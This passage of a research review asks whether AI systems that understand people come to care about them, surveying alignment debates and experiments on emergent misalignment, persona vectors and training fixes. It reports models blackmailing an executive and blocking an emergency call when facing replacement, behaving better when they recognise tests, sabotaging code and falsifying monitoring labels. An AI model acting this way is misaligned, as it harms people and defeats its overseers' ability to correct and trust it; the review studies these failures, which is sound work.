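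Affection is not a reliable sign of regard either. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who thought their paintings predicted the future and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested dating a painting, sealing it with a witness and seeing what happened, and perhaps talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers steered it towards "loving", its reply was warmer but encouraged the delusion by calling the paintings a profound gift.

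Steering could still help test for $w$. After convincing the dam system that nobody would ever learn of a release, engineers could steer its estimate of whether the campers can swim. If it held back more water when it estimated that they couldn't, that would be some evidence of regard.

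## The dispute over whether learning about people leads to regard for them

A dam system that knows whether the campers can swim has part of what it needs to protect them. AI researchers disagree about how much that knowledge helps. Some think a system that already understands what people want needs only a little more training to act on it, while others think almost all of the difficulty remains.

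### The genie that understood

In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a superintelligent AI could understand a person's wish without having the goal of doing what the person meant. He imagined someone who asks such an AI to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher is confused because the AI should have been clever enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate people.

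Bensinger was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who thought that an AI confused enough to "maximize human pleasure" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger argued that such an AI need not be confused. It could predict that people would hate the drip and go ahead anyway because its goal, as the programmers had written it, favoured the drip.

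His argument depends on the order of events. Programmers must give the AI a goal at the start, when it is too simple to understand them. It may later understand them very well, but it will use its existing goal to decide whether to change that goal. Suppose engineers give an early dam system, which can represent only gauges and gates, the goal of keeping injury reports at zero. Years later, the system works out that the engineers cared about the injuries and used the reports only to count them. Its predictions improve, but its goal still refers only to reports. The engineers could have told it to adopt their real goal once it could understand them. But they would have had to define "real goal" in terms that the early system could use, and any mistake in that definition would also have persisted.

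This is the Humean view of motivation applied to software. It shows that understanding people doesn't guarantee regard for them, but leaves open whether understanding can make regard easier to produce. Developers of language models also work in a different order. Pretraining teaches the model about people before post-training shapes its conduct, so developers can use concepts the model already has during post-training.

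### What GPT-4 changed

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should become more optimistic. His argument was about what MIRI called value identification or value specification, a task between understanding human values and caring about people. Some readers thought he was accusing MIRI of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, but he explicitly denied this. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people.

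| Task | What it would mean at the dam | Barnett's view of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding values | The system can predict what would harm the campers | It can, and MIRI never doubted that advanced AI would |
| Specifying values | Engineers have a usable way to score any outcome for how good or bad it is | It can do this almost as well as an average person |
| Caring about values | The system chooses releases because they are good for people | Its answers don't show this |

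GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked whether an outcome was good or bad, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett thought GPT-4's judgement was close to an ordinary person's. If he was right, developers would have a rough version of $V$ in the formula for regard, $U(s') + w\,V(h')$, but they would still have to get a system to maximise it.

Barnett gave evidence that MIRI had once expected this step to be hard. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true but doesn't keep her safe. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because it was told to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant.

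Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He worried about the complexity of human values because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which he considered harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

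Bensinger's reply was more relevant. He argued that a programmer could tell a system to ask GPT-4 what is good, but could just as easily tell it to phone a random number and ask whoever answered. Neither instruction would solve the problem unless somebody showed how to use the answer well. Another participant thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas a built-in language model could have access to all the relevant information and give advice at every step.

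Soares disputed how much GPT-4 had solved. He agreed that it could work out what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. But he thought the hard part of specifying a goal was finding one that would still be good if a very powerful AI pursued it as far as possible. Most people with common sense can't do that either. He thought very careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever they would want after more thought. He also put choosing a goal at less than a fifth of the whole problem, since most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

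Barnett considered ordinary human judgement a reasonable standard, and thought MIRI's own stories had implied it, since anyone can see what is wrong with flooding the room. That seems right for a system that carries out ordinary instructions. Engineers can now ask a language model which places a release might flood instead of listing them all themselves, and the answer may well include the campsite. But Soares's point matters when a system searches for the plan with the best score. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An engineer who asks about a single plan will probably never notice, but a system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that GPT-4 approves, and one of them may generate more power than any safe plan.

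Some participants also questioned whether "predicting" and "caring" were as distinct as Yudkowsky thought. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Another said current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making much more powerful models care reliably, even when users try to manipulate them.

### How a learned concept could become a goal

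In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth describes how training might turn a concept into a goal. The system would first need a concept of human values that developers could use. A simulation of every molecule in a town would predict everything the townspeople did, but nobody could look up their values in it. Neural networks trained only to predict often represent something like "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction in their activity, which makes the concept easier to find. Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

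Developers would then train the system further on ratings or other data about what people want. Such data are never a perfect guide, but the system could do well in training by using the concept of human values it already had. Suppose raters judge 1,000 releases from the dam, and 970 of their verdicts match whether the campers were safe. If the other 30 are random mistakes, no rule predicts the ratings better than "the campers are safe". But if all 30 are night releases in which the raters couldn't see the flooded tents, "the camera shows no flooded tents" predicts every verdict. With enough data, training will favour that rule, and the system will learn to flood the campsite at night.

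The ratings therefore have to be good enough to lead the system to human values but noisy enough to hide the pattern in the raters' mistakes. Wentworth warned that such data might not exist. He gave this route only a 10–20% chance of working if the system had a simple representation of human values, and about 10% overall. He thought the most likely failure was deception, which need not be intentional. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, he worried that developers who keep whatever seems to work will select for flaws they can't see. But if the route did work, he thought the result would be unusually good, because the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values and could help design safe successors.

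A commenter on Barnett's essay explained why knowing more about people might not improve these odds. Suppose that the campers' safety and the raters' approval fit the training data equally well, and that training favours whichever goal is simpler to specify given what the system already knows. Let $K$ be the number of bits needed to specify a goal. On a simple version of this assumption, the odds are

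$$\frac{P(\text{safety})}{P(\text{approval})} = 2^{\,K_{\text{approval}} - K_{\text{safety}}}.$$

A system that knows little about people might need 1,000 bits to specify safety and 990 to specify approval, which makes approval about 1,000 times as likely. A system with an excellent model of people might need only 30 and 20 bits, but approval is still about 1,000 times as likely. The odds of safety improve only if learning about people simplifies safety more than it simplifies approval. If the figures were 21 and 20, approval would be only twice as likely.

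### Early concepts and narrow targets

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic at the time, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that learning about people improves the odds of human-like motives. He reasons that a language model has to learn what "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" mean very early in training. It could understand these words without being motivated by them, but he thinks that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to structure its motives later.

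He contrasts this with evolution, a favourite example of Yudkowsky and Soares. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans use contraception. Selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genes until recently. A language model, however, already has the concept of honesty when developers train it to be honest.

Carlsmith also points out that developers have got quite human-like behaviour out of language models with fairly basic methods, and that this behaviour carries over reasonably well to new situations. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and many people took this as evidence that AI is hard to align. Carlsmith thinks anyone who does so should count the rarity of such episodes as evidence too. He admits that researchers who look inside models find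 human-like concepts partly because those are the ones they can recognise. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we really understood them.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) discusses a related idea that some developers rely on, which is that a pretrained model can play many characters and post-training can pick out the "helpful" and "harmless" ones without much difficulty. The essay grants that this has worked well so far, but argues that it is an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and a risky basis for making a superintelligence safe.

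On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training on human data makes AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that this "doesn't help much". In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, they compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically but remain hopeless. The comparison makes their position clear but gives little reason to accept it, because it assumes that the chances are hopeless, which Carlsmith disputes.

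In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared about people at all would more probably have a somewhat different $V$ than the correct $V$ with a small $w$. People who hope that an AI will care a little usually imagine the latter, with the AI spending a tiny share of its resources on giving people good lives. With a different $V$, an AI that cared about people getting what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. An AI might also hold people to the moral outlook of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

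An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Many humans want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change some things about them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could in principle build an AI that wants to do what we mean, which would avoid the need to list every human value, but they doubt that anyone could do it with today's training methods.

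These examples are about an AI powerful enough to remake the world to suit itself, and Carlsmith largely agrees that slightly wrong values in such an AI could be disastrous. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize control, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Image classifiers sometimes make mistakes no human would, yet many are reliable enough to use. Similarly, a dam system could have an odd concept of harm and still always refuse to lock out its operators.

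Such a system might be safe without having regard for anyone. It could refuse to lock out the operators and still give no weight to the campers. So Carlsmith's optimism about safety depends less on regard than his argument about early concepts may suggest, and part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about which motives an AI needs to be safe.

### Byrnes on "is" and "ought"

Yudkowsky has also argued that exposure to kindness is not enough to make an AI kind. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, he points out that cold weather makes some animals grow thicker fur only because they have inherited a mechanism for responding that way. Another species might just get cold. Similarly, a child who grows up among kind people may become kind partly because of a mechanism that an AI lacks.

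Steven Byrnes has worked out this idea in the most detail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he asks what you learn when you see a man called Ahmed in a queue. You learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue there get it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These are facts, and they give you a reason to join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Learning about Ahmed's mind doesn't by itself give you regard for him either, since hunters use theory of mind on animals they are about to kill.

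Most people do more than make predictions about Ahmed. If they like him, they may want to do as he does, and if he looks sad, they may feel sorry for him. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make fitting in and other people's feelings rewarding in themselves. Because almost everyone has these drives, we tend to assume that anyone who understands people has them. He thinks a capable agent without them would be indifferent to people, so he compares such agents to sociopaths.

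Language models are the obvious counterexample, since nobody gave them social drives and most of them seem fairly nice. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that a pretrained model outputs the words it predicts, so a prediction about what a kind person would write becomes a kind reply. Human brains can't turn predictions directly into speech this way, because predicting what someone will say involves hearing, whereas speaking involves commands to the mouth and throat. People imitate others because they want to. They may take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does.

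Suppose the dam's old logs often contain the words "campers below, holding the release". A language model trained on them learns to predict these words after a report of tents on the lower field. If engineers connect its output to the gates, this prediction keeps the gates closed. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn just as well from the same logs that operators hold the release when there are campers. But if its reward depended only on power generation, it would use that fact to predict what the operators would do, and open the gates whenever they wouldn't stop it.

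Byrnes therefore takes the niceness of language models as real but limited evidence about those models. He attributes about 99% of their abilities to imitation, and illustrates the idea with made-up figures for a difficult proof. An untrained network might have a $10^{-50}$ chance of producing the proof. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in doublings of that chance, pretraining would supply about 156 of 164, or 95%. Language models have since become extremely good at mathematics, partly through reinforcement learning, so imitation may now explain less of what they can do.

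### Why more reinforcement learning worries him

Byrnes expects post-training to erode what models inherit from human text. Suppose out of 100 responses from a pretrained model, 57 are nice and would stay nice in any situation, 3 are nice but would turn harmful if a good opportunity arose, and 40 are rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes most of the 40. But raters can't distinguish the 57 from the 3, so the ratio between them remains 19 to 1. Training for results then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects this to increase the share that would turn harmful. He cites reports that models trained to reason lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He grants that better-designed tasks could reduce the damage but doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

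*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks an AI can do impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. The search uses any method that works, so an AI rewarded for honesty can learn to avoid getting caught lying, and one rewarded for making someone happy can end up forcibly drugging them. Byrnes believes that imitation can't take AI very far beyond what humans already know. If he is right, a superintelligence would have to rely on search, whether it came from language models or some other design, and it would be ruthless unless its developers found a way to prevent that.

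As a remedy, Byrnes is looking for a reward function that makes other people's welfare matter to the agent. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two human drives that might serve as a starting point. With "Sympathy Reward", an agent gets positive reward from believing that someone it regards as a friend is happy, and negative reward from believing that the friend is suffering. With "Approval Reward", the reward depends on what the friend feels when thinking about the agent. Byrnes thinks that in humans this second drive develops into pride, honesty and respect for other people's preferences.

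Sympathy Reward by itself would be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin to maximise their pleasure. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this, but he sees several ways it could fail. The AI might not include humans among those whose feelings matter to it, just as people ignore the welfare of bacteria, or it might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

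Approval might also work only while there is some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody ever would. But he notes that people sometimes try to live up to what Jesus would think of them, or even a cartoon character, who can't catch them. He doesn't claim to have a solution, but he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks the target is less narrow.

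### Could imitation and reward work together?

Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected most strongly to the idea that an AI must either imitate or search ruthlessly. Humans search for ways to get what they want, and most are not ruthless. A language model trained further with reinforcement learning might likewise become very good at pursuing goals while keeping the human-like goals it started with.

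One commenter suggested how this could happen. People interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. A model might do the same if it helped choose what it learned from. Developers could also train its character throughout, instead of only at the beginning. The commenter thought such methods were more than 50% likely to produce nice AI systems, although the argument made him less confident about superintelligence.

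Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and develop entirely new sciences. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks the only workable test would be whether the ideas achieved some objective. As the models learned from that test, what they had inherited from humans would matter less and less.

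If a model started with 30 trillion tokens of human text and then learned from 270 trillion tokens of its own work, human text would be diluted to a tenth of its training data. That tenth could still have much more than a tenth of the influence, because what a model learns early affects what it tries later, and therefore what it gets rewarded for. Byrnes's reply shows that someone has to explain how a model's regard for people would survive so much learning, but not that the regard couldn't survive.

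Another commenter argued that pretending to care is a poor strategy. A person who exploited friends whenever it seemed safe would eventually lose them, because people are good at reading one another. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than people can watch their friends, and can also look inside it and put copies of it in invented situations. Other AI systems could also help decide which behaviour to reward, much as other people's judgements affected human evolution.

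Byrnes answered that a sufficiently clever AI with ruthless goals could copy anything useful a caring AI would do. It would act considerately whenever that served its goals, and it might recognise the invented situations as tests. If developers found signs of scheming inside it and trained those signs away, they might only teach it to hide the scheming. This reply is strongest for an AI much cleverer than its overseers. A less capable one would make mistakes, and training might then reward real consideration because that would be easier to learn than a perfect pretence.

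### Predictions that experiments could check

The two sides make different predictions about systems that researchers can already build or soon could.

| Experiment | Prediction if concepts readily shape motives | Prediction if regard needs a source of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same brief training in kindness to models with richer and poorer concepts of people | The model with richer concepts protects people in more situations that its training did not cover | Richer concepts mainly improve predictions of what people will approve of |
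| Reward a language model for results over a long period, while continuing to train its character | It still protects people when it believes that nobody is watching | It becomes less considerate whenever consideration no longer pays |
| Train an agent from scratch among simulated people, with no reward for their welfare | It may learn to understand them and also come to protect them | It learns to predict them and uses them |
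| Add a reward that depends on how the simulated people feel | Protection improves, but may not have needed this reward | Protection appears mainly because of this reward |

Following Wentworth's argument, researchers could run a more specific test in which raters either make random errors or have a consistent blind spot, such as an inability to see tents at night. A model should more often learn to keep the campers safe if the errors are random, but learn to satisfy the raters if they have a blind spot and give enough ratings. The difference should appear when the model controls the gates after dark.

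Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only by rewarding checkable results, and got one that wasn't callous. He would probably be confused if heavy reinforcement learning made a model's reasoning unreadable in any language and the model still wasn't callous. He did not say that either result would change his mind.

When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed a test of moral invention. The test is to train a next-generation model only on text written up to 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the model to answer that the machines should find out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of following a fixed list of values. A model that came up with this answer would show some ability to think for itself about what is worth pursuing, but the answer would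 not show that the model would pursue it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would learn less from the other experiments, because they think an AI's good behaviour in a familiar setting reveals little about what it would do with far more options. Researchers could test a small version of this claim by training the dam system when it controls only the gates, then also letting it edit the staff rota and switch off the campsite camera. If it was considerate only because the operators could stop it, it should start using these new powers against them.

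## Experiments that change how models treat people

Suppose that a language model controls the dam and holds back the water whenever there are campers below. Engineers train it briefly on something unrelated to dams or people, and afterwards it opens the gates with campers below. If it can still work out where the campers are, whether they can swim and what the water would do to them, the training has changed how it treats people without removing its concept of them. In the formula for regard, this would mean that training changed $w$, the weight on people's welfare, but not the predictions. If the model has lost some of this knowledge, it may be opening the gates only because it fails to predict the harm.

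Researchers have changed models' behavior in this way many times. They have less often measured what the models knew before and after, and those measurements seldom covered knowledge about people.

### Hostility from insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model a little extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

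*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of hostile answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The hostility largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice. They used wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as its first three ideas. o3-mini also became misaligned through reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded wrong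 answers, although the reward was only a number and gave the model no hostile text to copy.

After training on insecure code had made the model hostile, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the hostility, and even examples unrelated to ethics could help. Two hundred such examples are too few to teach a model what people are like, so the hostile model had probably kept most of what it knew about them. This evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues mainly checked that the model's answers were coherent during these experiments.

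### Did the hostile models still understand people?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, came closest to testing this. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. GPT-4o then rated the models' answers to open questions from 0 to 100 for acceptability.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
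| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The four models also answered 228 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, before and after training. None showed a statistically detectable loss of general knowledge, even though their conduct had changed greatly.

Their portrayals of people deteriorated more. Costa and Vicente had each model answer 30 questions about morality in the role of 100 different characters. For example, a model playing a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants had to say how far it agreed that children should learn respect for authority. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time before this training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. The models also contradicted themselves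 more when they answered the same question again in the same role.

These models may have become worse at telling people apart, in which case their concept of people changed along with their behavior. Or they may still have represented how a tour guide differs from a soldier but become worse at acting out the difference. Costa and Vicente found that Qwen3-235B's representations of 1,000 characters varied in fewer ways after it was trained on insecure code. This loss was clearest in the last layers, just before the model produces words, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Testing the models on altered false-belief stories before and after training would be more direct.

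Some models also become hostile more readily than others. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. They tested each model's science knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions before and after.

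| Model | Average increase in bad behaviour | Change in capability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, so Llama is better evidence that conduct can change while knowledge stays about the same. Qwen3.8 may have resisted because the training method, LoRA, reached only part of its unusual architecture. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became hostile, so developers could often prevent the hostility by stopping training early.

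Training can also change a model that still gives few misaligned answers to Betley's questions. Across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the study's scale.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to portray many characters, including villains, and that bad examples make it more likely to answer as a villain. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Steering the original model towards the most effective one, which represented a "toxic persona", caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed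 the misalignment. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

Nadaf found evidence that the villain character exists in the model before harmful training starts. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, first with the speaker described as reckless and then as careful. Comparing the model's activity in the two cases gave him a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added them to the untouched model, misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4%. Removing a random set of directions changed nothing. But removing the directions he found also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so he may have blocked more than the villain character.

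It is less clear where the villain comes from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced these persona features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models hostile, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did. To become hostile, a model may need examples of an assistant behaving like a villain, not just text about villains. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity before the harmful training helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

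If this explanation is right, a model can use the same concept of people to play either a nurse or a poisoner. This partly supports Carlsmith's view that concepts learned early shape a model's later motives, but those concepts include cruelty as well as honesty.

A hostile model may also be able to describe its own conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training, matching changes in their actual behaviour. The harmful models thus resemble Brink's amoralist, who knows what counts as wrong and doesn't care, although a model could also produce such ratings as part of playing a villain.

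### Persona vectors and false beliefs

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. The distance that fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions correlated strongly with how much it then showed the trait. They proposed using the vectors to screen training data for problems before training. They also found that training on wrong solutions to maths problems made a model more evil, even though such mistakes don't harm anyone.

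Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, investigated why. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong the answers were. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most badly wrong mathematics.

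The researchers measured what the model believed before and after. It had learned to state wrong answers, but when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, it still gave the right one a higher probability. Its general abilities hardly changed. This is the clearest measurement of a model's conduct changing while its knowledge remains, although the knowledge was about subjects such as sums and recipes, not people.

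The same pattern appeared when researchers changed a single fact from the news. The more the model still believed the true version, the more misaligned it became. One version of the training taught the model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. Another had the model read about a consistent world in which the claim was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, apparently because the model came closer to believing what it said. Persona vectors detected that both datasets contained falsehoods, but not which would cause more misalignment.

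If engineers at the dam trained the system to report "no campers" when it could see tents, the training might also make it hostile in situations unrelated to camping.

### Blackmail and a disabled alarm

Existing models can also harm people without special training. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive at the company in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. This study was the source of the blackmail test in which Sofroniew and colleagues later steered Claude towards desperation and calm.

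In a harsher scenario, a model could cause a manager's death by blocking an emergency call. The Decoder reports that most models blocked the call when they had a conflicting goal or faced replacement, even after a warning about the consequences. GPT-4.5's output justified this as protecting "American interests".

Lynch and colleagues did not compare models before and after an intervention, so the evidence about knowledge comes from the models' written reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that chose blackmail. The model wrote that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then argued that its goal of serving American interests took priority. It recognised the moral problem but did not mention what exposure would do to the executive. A model with better training wrote that the emails could destroy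 his marriage, and declined. The first model surely knew that affairs end marriages, but it may not have used that knowledge when choosing, like the psychopathic prisoners who took another's perspective only when asked.

The models might also have been playing along with an obvious fiction. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. So it behaved worse when it apparently believed a real person would suffer. But the researchers did not control what it believed, and the same things that led it to suspect a test may also have made it more careful.

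The set-up was artificial in other ways. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that placing the affair and the planned replacement so close together in the emails all but suggested blackmail. They knew of no case of such blackmail in real use. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the character of Claude, which it could stop playing.

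Later models do much better on these tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, as of May 2026 every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had avoided blackmail completely. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly partly because it could recognise tests. When Anthropic steered it against recognising them, it misbehaved in some cases.

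Models still do harm in other situations. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels that a monitoring system relied on.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training improve a model's conduct in situations the training doesn't cover. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

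| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with the ethical reasons explained | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect by themselves, but examples that explained the reasons for the behaviour had much more. The advice data worked just as well with far fewer tokens, even though the user, not the AI, faced the temptation in those examples. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how it should act.

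Training on situations like the tests improved the model's test scores but not its results in a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on the advice data improved both. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score could have concluded that a model had become considerate when it had only learned to recognise one kind of trap.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered more of the constitution generally behaved better, but reinforcement learning improved recall without improving answers to open questions about values. The models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what they themselves think, because they had learned what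 Claude was supposed to value more thoroughly than they had adopted those values.

These experiments measured knowledge of Anthropic's rules, not knowledge of people. The results are still evidence against a simple version of the view that understanding leads to regard, because a model can get better at reciting what it should care about without behaving any better.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, when Kutasov and colleagues found that a few methods carried over to new situations but others, including the most obvious one, did not.

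### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

If models imitate the AIs described in their training data, developers could include better examples from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself.

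| Material about AI in the training data | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% |
| About 1% extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. It also helped on questions the researchers had written no documents about, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one (9% against 34%).

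Tice and colleagues did measure knowledge. The models with good examples averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven tests of facts, reasoning and other abilities, too small a gap to explain such a difference in conduct. But good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

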